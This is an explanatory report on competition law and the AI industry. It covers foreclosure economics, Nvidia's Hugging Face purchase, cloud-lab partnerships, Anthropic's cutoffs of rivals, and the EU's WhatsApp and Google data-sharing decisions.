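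If no other model is good enough, the rival has to close and all its users must look elsewhere. The lab gains $8 per original user and loses $4 if 40% of them choose its application. But if other labs sell models that are nearly as good, the rival can switch to one of them and keep most of its users. Perhaps 10% leave, and half of those go to the lab. The lab then gains $1 per original user and still loses $4, so it would have done better to keep selling to the rival.

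Making the rival's service slower or less reliable can be profitable even when cutting it off completely is not. If the same 10% leave but the rival stays on the lab's model, the lab still gains $1 and loses only 40 cents. However, the rival may notice and switch to another lab. Price competition between labs can also make foreclosure more attractive. If it cuts the lab's margin on the rival's users from $4 to $1, the lab has less to lose and needs only 5% of them to move.

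### Two formal models

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, builds a mathematical model of this quieter kind of foreclosure. One dominant lab sells access to its model and runs its own application. It first sets the API price and the quality of service, such as speed, reliability and features, that each application gets. Rivals decide whether to enter, and then all the firms invest in their applications and compete for users. The lab gives its rivals worse service than its own application if

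α m s₀[(1 − s₀) + s] > pρη / q.

The left side is the gain from attracting users, which depends on how much the AI model matters to an application's quality (α), the lab's margin on its own application (m), that application's market share (s₀) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the API revenue at risk, which depends on the API price (p), the chance that a rival enters (ρ), how strongly entry responds to quality (η) and the quality that rivals get (q). The gap in quality grows with α and m and shrinks as p and η rise, which matches the trade-off between $20 and $4. These results hold only for small changes around a given outcome, because market shares and entry would also adjust.

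Besanson's main caveat is that the real market has at least three major suppliers, and software that routes requests among them makes switching easier. In the mathematical model, η has to cover everything a badly treated rival might do, including closing down and moving to another lab. Where moving is easy, η is high and the quality gap may disappear. Besanson concludes that conditions for foreclosure are strongest at Google and OpenAI, and that Anthropic poses little risk in consumer products but more in programming tools. These rankings rest partly on judgement, so they are more useful for deciding where an authority should look than as evidence against any firm.

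A lab could also keep its best model from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 generally but limited a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability. Besanson argues that competition among ordinary models would do little to erode the resulting advantage. An authority would have to separate the safety reason from any commercial one. It could check whether the lab used a model in its own applications while refusing it to outside developers with equally good security.

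*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a merger between a lab and the only firm that adapts its model for users. The merger removes the licence fee between them, so the firm adapts and uses the model more. It also commits the firm to that model, even if a newcomer later offers one that is cheaper to adapt. If experience with the first model greatly reduces the later cost of adapting it, the merger raises profits and benefits users. If experience reduces that cost only a little, the harm from losing the option to switch can outweigh the benefit of removing the fee.

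The newcomer in this model faces customer foreclosure because the merger takes away the only buyer. Real markets have many buyers, and an integrated firm can use other firms' AI models as well as its own. Microsoft, for example, offers models from several labs despite its stake in OpenAI. An authority assessing a merger should therefore ask whether the buyer would remain free to choose among AI models, and how much of its experience with one would carry over to another.

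### Nvidia's moves beyond chips

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models and data, for $12.9 billion. The site hosts over 3 million models and more than 18 million developers use it, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

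Nvidia would have some ability to do this. It could rank models tuned for its own chips higher, or delay and degrade support for AMD's chips in the site's widely used software. It could not keep most of the models exclusive to the site, since anyone may copy them elsewhere. The incentive looks stronger than in the lab example, because Nvidia would risk little revenue from Hugging Face to protect a far larger business. It sold about $130 billion of products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and at its 75% gross margin an extra 0.1% of sales would add almost $100 million in gross profit. But Nvidia also benefits when more people run open-weight models, and it would lose some of that demand if developers abandoned the site.

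The effect would probably fall on small developers and the chip makers trying to win them over, because large developers such as Google and Anthropic do not rely on Hugging Face to choose their accelerators. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and independent and not to favour its own hardware. This addresses the right concern, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay in supporting AMD's chips was deliberate. A binding settlement with a monitor would be a stronger safeguard than a public promise.

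方 reported that by 29 October the Justice Department had not publicly issued a second request, the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review, or moved to block the purchase. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) gave the same timetable that Nvidia had announced in September.

The questions run alongside a wider Justice Department investigation, begun under President Biden, of Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other firms and its sales methods. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* reports that officials want to know whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. If Nvidia did, the single-profit argument would be a weak defence. A long queue for chips suggests that Nvidia charges less for them than it could,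 so it may be collecting part of their value through the other products. The practice could also leave rival makers of networking equipment without the sales they need to survive.

French officials have also been investigating Nvidia, after a raid in September 2023. Stan described that case as still open in late October 2026, and neither investigation had led to a public finding against Nvidia by then.

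### Cloud firms and the labs they fund

Labs need vast computing power long before they have the revenue to pay for it, and the large cloud providers have supplied much of the money and the computers. In January 2025 FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud providers had obtained shares of revenue, rights to be consulted on or to control some decisions, and in some cases exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The cloud providers gained access to the labs' models and to confidential technical and business information.

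FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to switch clouds and for other developers to get computing power, but they did not conclude that any deal broke the law. The spending commitments also give a cloud firm an advantage over other investors. Suppose a cloud firm invests $4 billion in a lab, which must spend $3 billion of that on the firm's computing services, and those services cost the firm $1.5 billion to provide. The firm's net cost is $2.5 billion, while a pension fund buying the same stake would pay the full $4 billion.

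Barnett sees the same deals as an efficient division of labour. Labs are good at research, while cloud firms have money and data centres. Few other investors would have taken such large risks on a company without profits. In Barnett's view, Microsoft's money probably helped OpenAI overtake Google, which had invented much of the underlying technology. A critic should therefore show that OpenAI could have entered as quickly on other terms. Barnett also points out that Microsoft and its venture fund took part in about 132 investments in generative AI between July 2019 and December 2025, some in OpenAI's competitors, such as Mistral.

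Exclusivity between Microsoft and OpenAI has weakened considerably. At first, OpenAI had to use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 this requirement became a right of first refusal, which Microsoft gave up that October. OpenAI has bought computing from several other providers, including CoreWeave, with which it signed an $11.9 billion contract in March 2025. This is good evidence against the fear that Microsoft would keep OpenAI for itself. But in the October agreement, OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

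The number of Microsoft's investments is weaker evidence, because an investor with stakes in several competing labs has less reason to want them to undercut one another. It is also unclear how much the terms would have loosened without pressure from regulators. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while authorities in several countries were examining the partnership. Still, Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which buys computing from each, so funding from a cloud firm does not necessarily tie a lab to one supplier.

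### Labs that compete with their customers

The lab in the worked example has close counterparts in programming tools. Cursor built its product largely on Anthropic's models, and in February 2025 Anthropic launched a competitor, Claude Code. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held over 70% of the market, in roughly equal shares. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to build competing products without its approval, a restriction that, read literally, could cover Cursor.

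Anthropic has cut off competitors several times. In 2025 it restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a programming tool that OpenAI was about to buy, and later for OpenAI. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. Later events suggest that OpenAI was the real target of the Windsurf restriction, though the case is often presented as foreclosure of an application. After OpenAI's purchase fell through and Cognition bought Windsurf, Anthropic restored Windsurf's access. It also continued to supply Cursor. Refusing to help a rival lab test or train its models differs from refusing to supply an independent application, though both can harm competition if the company cut off has no alternative supplier.

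An application developer can currently switch from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google, which sell similar models, or fall back on cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Brookings warns that all three American firms have similar restrictions and want to sell applications, so they might shut out the same developers. It favours a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. Such a rule would mainly help against slower service or late access to new models, which a developer may not notice in time to switch.

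Phones raise the question of customer foreclosure. In 2025 Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's devices, alleging a conspiracy to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. They dropped the claims against Apple in September 2026 without disclosing terms (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). A court has since refused to let OpenAI see the settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. The claims against OpenAI go to a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

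The claim will depend largely on how many users OpenAI's rivals could reach only through Apple's integration. In *Microsoft* (2001), the appeals court said that an exclusive contract usually has to close off roughly 40 or 50% of a market to be unlawful under Section 1, though a monopolist can break Section 2 with less. If half of all chatbot use were on iPhones and a tenth of that went through Apple's built-in link to ChatGPT, the contract would cover 5% of the market. iPhone owners can also download xAI's Grok as a separate app, and Apple has since turned to Google for AI models. On these facts the claim looks weak, unless the companies can show that being built in gave ChatGPT an advantage rivals could not match with an app.

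### Influence without control

Merger law works best when one firm buys another. In the EU, the Commission can review a deal only if it brings a lasting change of control. Section 7 of the US Clayton Act is broader because it also covers purchases of minority stakes and assets. But a firm that hires people and takes a non-exclusive licence may not have bought either. Jackson and Hogg warn that partnerships and hiring deals can extend market power while staying below the thresholds at which firms must notify authorities of a merger.

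British law allows the CMA to review a deal that gives one firm "material influence" over another. But the CMA decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft's influence dated from 2019 and had not since grown into control. The partnership had changed substantially over those years, but no single step was large enough to count as a merger.

Hiring deals are even harder to classify. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a lab that made a chatbot, and paid a reported $650 million for a licence and related rights. The CMA treated the deal as a merger, since the team and its know-how had moved to Microsoft, but cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The European Commission closed its inquiry after a court ruling limited the cases that national authorities could refer to it.

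Nvidia's deal with Groq raises the same problem at a much larger scale. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its top executives. Stan writes that the Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. Groq still exists and can license its designs to others, but a licensee would get the designs without many of the people who know how to improve them. In its Inflection review, the CMA looked at what had moved from one company to the other, an approach that suits such a case better than a test of share ownership.

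Authorities can also use the rules on agreements, Section 1 and Article 101, which don't require a change of control. These rules work well against exclusivity clauses and spending commitments, because a court can strike out the term that causes the harm. They are of little use against a hiring deal, which does harm by removing an independent competitor and may contain no restrictive clause.

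## Essential facilities and the duty to give rivals access

A firm that loses access to a competitor's AI model or messaging app may ask a court to restore it. The court will usually refuse, because even a monopolist may generally choose whom it deals with. The main exception is for an essential facility, which is an input that rivals need and cannot reproduce. Its owner may have to share it with them.

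The general rule protects the incentive to build. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and would earn its owner $12 billion. If the owner expects a court to make it share on terms that cut those earnings to $9 billion, it will not build the data centre, and rivals will have no facility to use. A court that orders sharing must also set the price, since the owner could otherwise demand more than any rival could afford. *Antitrust Antidote*, by Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, cites the economist Dennis Carlton's objection that this turns courts into regulators without a regulator's expertise.

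### The American exception

In *Terminal Railroad* (1912), an association of railways controlled the bridges that trains used to cross the Mississippi at St Louis. The Supreme Court required the association to let competitors use them. Lawyers often trace the essential facilities doctrine to this case, but John Taladay points out in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023) that the case concerned a group of firms acting together rather than a single owner refusing access.

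A federal appeals court set out the usual test for the doctrine in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). AT&T had refused to connect MCI, a new long-distance company, to the local telephone lines it needed to reach customers. The test has four elements: a monopolist controls the facility, a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist denies the competitor its use, and sharing is feasible.

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) relied on different reasoning. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The company ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because giving up those sales made little business sense except as a way to weaken the rival.

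In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court narrowed this exception. A customer complained that Verizon had given rival phone companies poor access to its network, which telecoms law required it to share. The Court found no antitrust violation and said *Aspen* was at or near the outer limit of liability. Unlike the ski company, Verizon had not ended a voluntary arrangement. The Court added that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it in this case.

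The doctrine barely survives in some lower courts. AliveCor made software that used heart-rate data from the Apple Watch to detect irregular rhythms. Apple changed its algorithm, stopped sharing data from the old one and added its own detection feature. In January 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Apple but seemed to recognise two exceptions to the general rule, one for ending a profitable relationship and one for essential facilities. Wong-Ervin and colleagues find the second troubling and note that other courts accept only the first.

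Plaintiffs have a better chance when they can show more than a refusal to deal. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026) highlights a 2023 appeal in which the court would not apply the strict refusal-to-deal test to a supplier accused of threatening distributors that bought from a newcomer. By that logic, a dominant lab that cut off developers for also using a rival's model would be at greater legal risk than one that simply stopped selling to a competitor.

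A plaintiff also has to show in which market competition suffered. In 2025 a maker of protein bars bought the only producer of a fat substitute, which then stopped supplying three of the bar maker's competitors. A New York court dismissed their suit in February 2026, partly because they had not defined the market for the finished products. An application developer suing a lab would likewise have to define the market in which its application competes.

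Erik Hovenkamp argues in CPI Antitrust Chronicle that courts should treat a platform's refusals to deal more like the tying in *Microsoft*, because the platform's owner might shut out rivals in a neighbouring market. This approach would suit disputes between labs and application developers better than *Aspen*, which involved two companies selling the same thing.

### Indispensability in EU law

The main EU test comes from *Bronner* (1998). Bronner, the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper, wanted to use the country's only national home-delivery service, but its much larger competitor Mediaprint, which ran the service, refused. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal is abusive only if it would probably eliminate all competition from the firm seeking access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The post,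 shops and kiosks counted as substitutes, even if they worked less well. Bronner also could not rely on its newspaper being too small to afford its own delivery service. It had to show that a second service would be unprofitable even for a publisher with Mediaprint's circulation.

The Court has since limited the test. According to Schrepel's *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (2026), the test does not cover firms that grant access on unfair terms, or publicly funded infrastructure that the firm does not own. In February 2025, the Court added a much larger exception in *Android Auto*. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen, compatible with an Italian app for drivers of electric cars. The Court held that access need not be indispensable if the owner developed a platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings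 to use it", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The owner may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible, and it may charge an appropriate fee.

*Bronner* protects a firm that built something for its own use and wants to keep it to itself. Cloud providers and AI labs build many of their services for outside customers, so *Android Auto* could apply to much of the AI stack, but only where the owner is dominant.

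### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users through Meta's WhatsApp for Business API, which Meta opened to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. The AI assistant Luzia launched there in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity. From November 2024, Meta let them reply to users' questions for free. On 15 October 2025, it banned general-purpose assistants from the API, immediately for new ones and from 15 January 2026 for those already there, as Schrepel recounts. The ban would leave Meta AI as the only one remaining.

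The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. According to Schrepel, Meta let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp from 4 March 2026 for a fee of €0.0490 to €0.1323 a message, depending on the user's country. A user who receives ten replies a day would cost the assistant's provider €14.70 to €39.69 over a 30-day month. Few providers could recover that, because most people pay nothing for an assistant. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

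On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free replies, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, up to a maximum of three years. The Commission may issue such an interim order if it sees a likely breach and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, it had done so only once before under its current powers, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

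The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) provisionally finds that Meta has dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, and that its conduct threatens competition in a second market, general-purpose assistants. The Commission therefore did not have to show that Meta dominates assistants, a market whose boundary is hard to draw. It relied on Article 102 because none of the DMA's fixed duties fits. For example, the law firm Steptoe explains that the DMA requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services but not to admit assistants.

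The Commission set *Bronner* aside because Meta had built the interface for other companies and had already let assistants use it. It wrote in the full decision, published on 20 October, that "access does not need to be indispensable". The Commission asked instead whether Meta had departed from competition on the merits and whether its conduct could exclude rivals. It treated the ban as an outright refusal and the fee as equivalent to one. The history of supply helped to decide which test applied here, whereas in earlier cases where a dominant firm cut off a customer, Schrepel notes, it counted as evidence within the refusal-to-supply test.

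Meta argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first argument has some force, because ChatGPT found most of its users through its own website and app and could probably do without WhatsApp. A smaller assistant such as Luzia is more likely to need it. Meta also complained that some of the world's largest companies would get free use of a service for which many European businesses pay, and the order indeed does not distinguish between OpenAI and a start-up.

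Schrepel compared the decision with 108 Commission decisions and EU court judgments on access. He criticises it for using a new test and for setting a price of zero, which no earlier Commission order under Article 102 had done. He also criticises it for not saying what fee would be lawful. Meta therefore cannot tell whether it could charge one cent once the order ends.

The decision also holds that a firm that has voluntarily opened such a platform cannot later argue that access weakens its incentive to invest. This is reasonable for an interface that Meta has already built. But other firms will know that they may not be able to close a platform or start charging for it after opening it, so some may open fewer platforms or charge from the beginning.

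Meta said in June that it would appeal to the EU's General Court, but it is unclear whether it has done so. There is a precedent for success, since the court suspended an interim order against the data company IMS Health in 2001 and the Commission later withdrew the order, according to Steptoe. If judges decided that *Bronner* applies to WhatsApp after all, the Commission would have to show that assistants have no substitute for WhatsApp, which would be difficult.

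### Accelerators and cloud capacity

No one can train a frontier model without accelerators, but a legal claim against Nvidia would depend on whether rivals can train one without Nvidia's accelerators. Google and Amazon have designed their own, which Anthropic uses alongside Nvidia's. Under *Bronner*, a start-up would have to show more than that it cannot afford to design its own. Nvidia also sells to a wide range of customers, so a complaint would more likely concern the price or a place in the queue than a refusal to sell.

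Scarcity makes a duty to share harder to carry out. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 AI chips and customers want 150,000. If a court orders it to serve one rival in full, other customers get fewer chips. If the court orders it to give everyone two-thirds of what they request, a customer that needs 10,000 chips will ask for 15,000 to get them. Sharing would be technically feasible, but much harder than letting another train cross a bridge with spare capacity.

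CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, does not run out in this way, and Nvidia built it for outside developers. Both facts favor applying the *Android Auto* rule. However, Nvidia opened CUDA to people programming Nvidia's chips, and AMD would want to run CUDA programs on its own. An EU court would have to extend the rule considerably to require Nvidia to allow that.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports an FTC finding that one large cloud provider gave a start-up lower priority for its leading chips in order to serve a large lab that was its partner. The start-up would probably lose an essential facilities case, because it could try other cloud providers or, with enough money, build a data centre as xAI did. In the EU, *Android Auto* might spare it from proving that access is indispensable, but it would still have to prove that the provider is dominant, and even Amazon has only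 about 30% of worldwide cloud spending. A rule against favouring partners would help more than a right of access, because a regulator could check whether the provider had followed its own queue.

### Google's search data and Android

Search data is probably the best candidate for an essential facility in AI. Assistants search the web for current information, and search engines learn to rank pages from what people type and click. Although Microsoft and Brave have their own search engines, Google has had over 90% of the European search market for many years, and a small rival cannot observe enough rare searches to learn from them. Google can share copies of its data without losing any, so the main obstacle to sharing is privacy.

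Wong-Ervin and colleagues quote lawyers and economists who think rivals can work around a lack of data more easily than a lack of physical infrastructure. A newcomer may need relevant data, but not as much as Google has. This argument is plausible for an assistant that can buy results from another search engine, but less so for a company trying to build a search engine that matches Google's on unusual questions.

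In the United States, Google must share data with rivals as a remedy for another antitrust violation. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. His September 2025 remedies require Google to give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some data from its search index, along with some data on how users interact with results. Google must also supply them with search results and text ads for up to five years. This fits Thomas Nachbar's view, in CPI Antitrust Chronicle, that the essential facilities doctrine works better as a remedy than as a separate violation.

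AI firms can qualify for the data and the search results. That could matter to OpenAI, whose head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, testified in 2025 that Google had refused to supply the company with search results. Judge Mehta also banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search engine and Gemini app, but let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default positions.

*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that the courts found serious violations but left Google with the means to repeat them. US enforcers have asked an appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google share search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the same court to overturn the monopoly finding. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December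 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are also still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies, and Google says the government's proposals go further than the judge intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

The DMA already requires Google to share search data on fair terms, so the EU did not need to prove a violation. Google's first proposal removed 90 to 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must provide (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*). A provider of an assistant with a search function can obtain anonymised records of what people searched for, which results they saw and what they clicked. To qualify, the provider must have at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU and either two years' activity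 there or, if it is newer, more than €50 million in capital.

The provider may use the data to improve how its assistant finds and ranks web pages, but not to train a general-purpose model. At least 1,000 users must share the combination of location, device type and language in each record, up from 50 in the Commission's draft. Google must also remove queries containing rare terms, such as full names and street addresses. These protections make the data less useful to small rivals, because rare searches are the hardest for them to collect themselves.

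Google may charge its extra costs plus a reasonable return on the extra capital it needs. Suppose preparing and delivering the data costs €10 million a year and ties up €20 million of capital. If Google's average cost of capital is 8%, it can normally charge at most €11.6 million in total, or €2.32 million each if five recipients split it equally. It can ask very large search providers for more. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* warns that such small sums give Google little reason to cooperate and that it could gain more by delaying. The decision provides no temporary access while the parties settle the price.

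A second decision from the same day covers Android, the operating system used by about 60% of Europe's mobile users. Google must give rival assistants free access to 11 features on equal terms with its own services, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Users will be able to wake ChatGPT by voice, for example, or let it operate other apps for them. Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027, but Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

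Schwartz (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, that Google has appealed both decisions to the General Court. An appeal does not by itself suspend the duties, and Google must start sharing search data in January 2027. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that the Android decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now provide. The risk is real, since a hijacked assistant that can operate other apps could do serious damage. But the Commission lets Google require independent certification for the most sensitive features, which addresses much of the concern.

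### Model APIs and AI neutrality

A frontier model's API is a weak candidate for an essential facility as long as several labs sell similar models. When Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access in 2025, it ended a business relationship, as the ski company did in *Aspen*. But Windsurf could offer its users models from OpenAI and Google, and Menlo Ventures estimates Anthropic's share of spending on model APIs at 40%, below the usual level for monopoly power or dominance. Capacity also matters, because every customer uses some of the lab's limited computing power. Anthropic said at the time that it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships.

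The legal position could change quickly in the EU if one lab became dominant. Labs build their APIs for outside developers, so under the reasoning in the WhatsApp decision, a dominant lab might not be allowed to withdraw access or raise its price sharply, even if developers had other options. The lab could still try to justify withholding a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a US law that would apply to model providers even before they become dominant. It would forbid them to discriminate unreasonably among similar customers in price, speed or quality of service. The duty would also cover a provider's own applications and companies it has invested in. The law would ban fees for switching models and prevent providers from using customers' confidential information to compete with them. It would allow exceptions for security, sanctions and foreign adversaries.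 Providers could still charge more for faster service, as long as the terms did not discriminate unreasonably.

Their case rests partly on the idea of a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has market power for a few months after a major release. Developers can lose customers within those months, while an antitrust suit would take years. But the leading models have recently been close enough in quality that many developers could switch, so it is doubtful that each new leader gains much power. The harm is more plausible in programming tools, where the leading labs also sell their own products.

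The draft leaves unclear who counts as a similar customer. Ramzanali and Rajan say the draft would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic could reply that a company about to join OpenAI was in a different position from an independent customer such as Cursor. The draft also bars a provider from favouring its own businesses when computing power is scarce. If demand suddenly exceeded capacity, OpenAI might have to slow ChatGPT along with the applications that compete with it.

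The draft sets no minimum size for the labs it covers, so a new lab with a handful of customers would owe the same duties as OpenAI. If the new lab gave its first large customer special treatment, it would have to be able to show that this was reasonable. A revenue threshold would exempt small labs without a dispute over how to define the market, but it could still cover a large lab that has little power over its customers.
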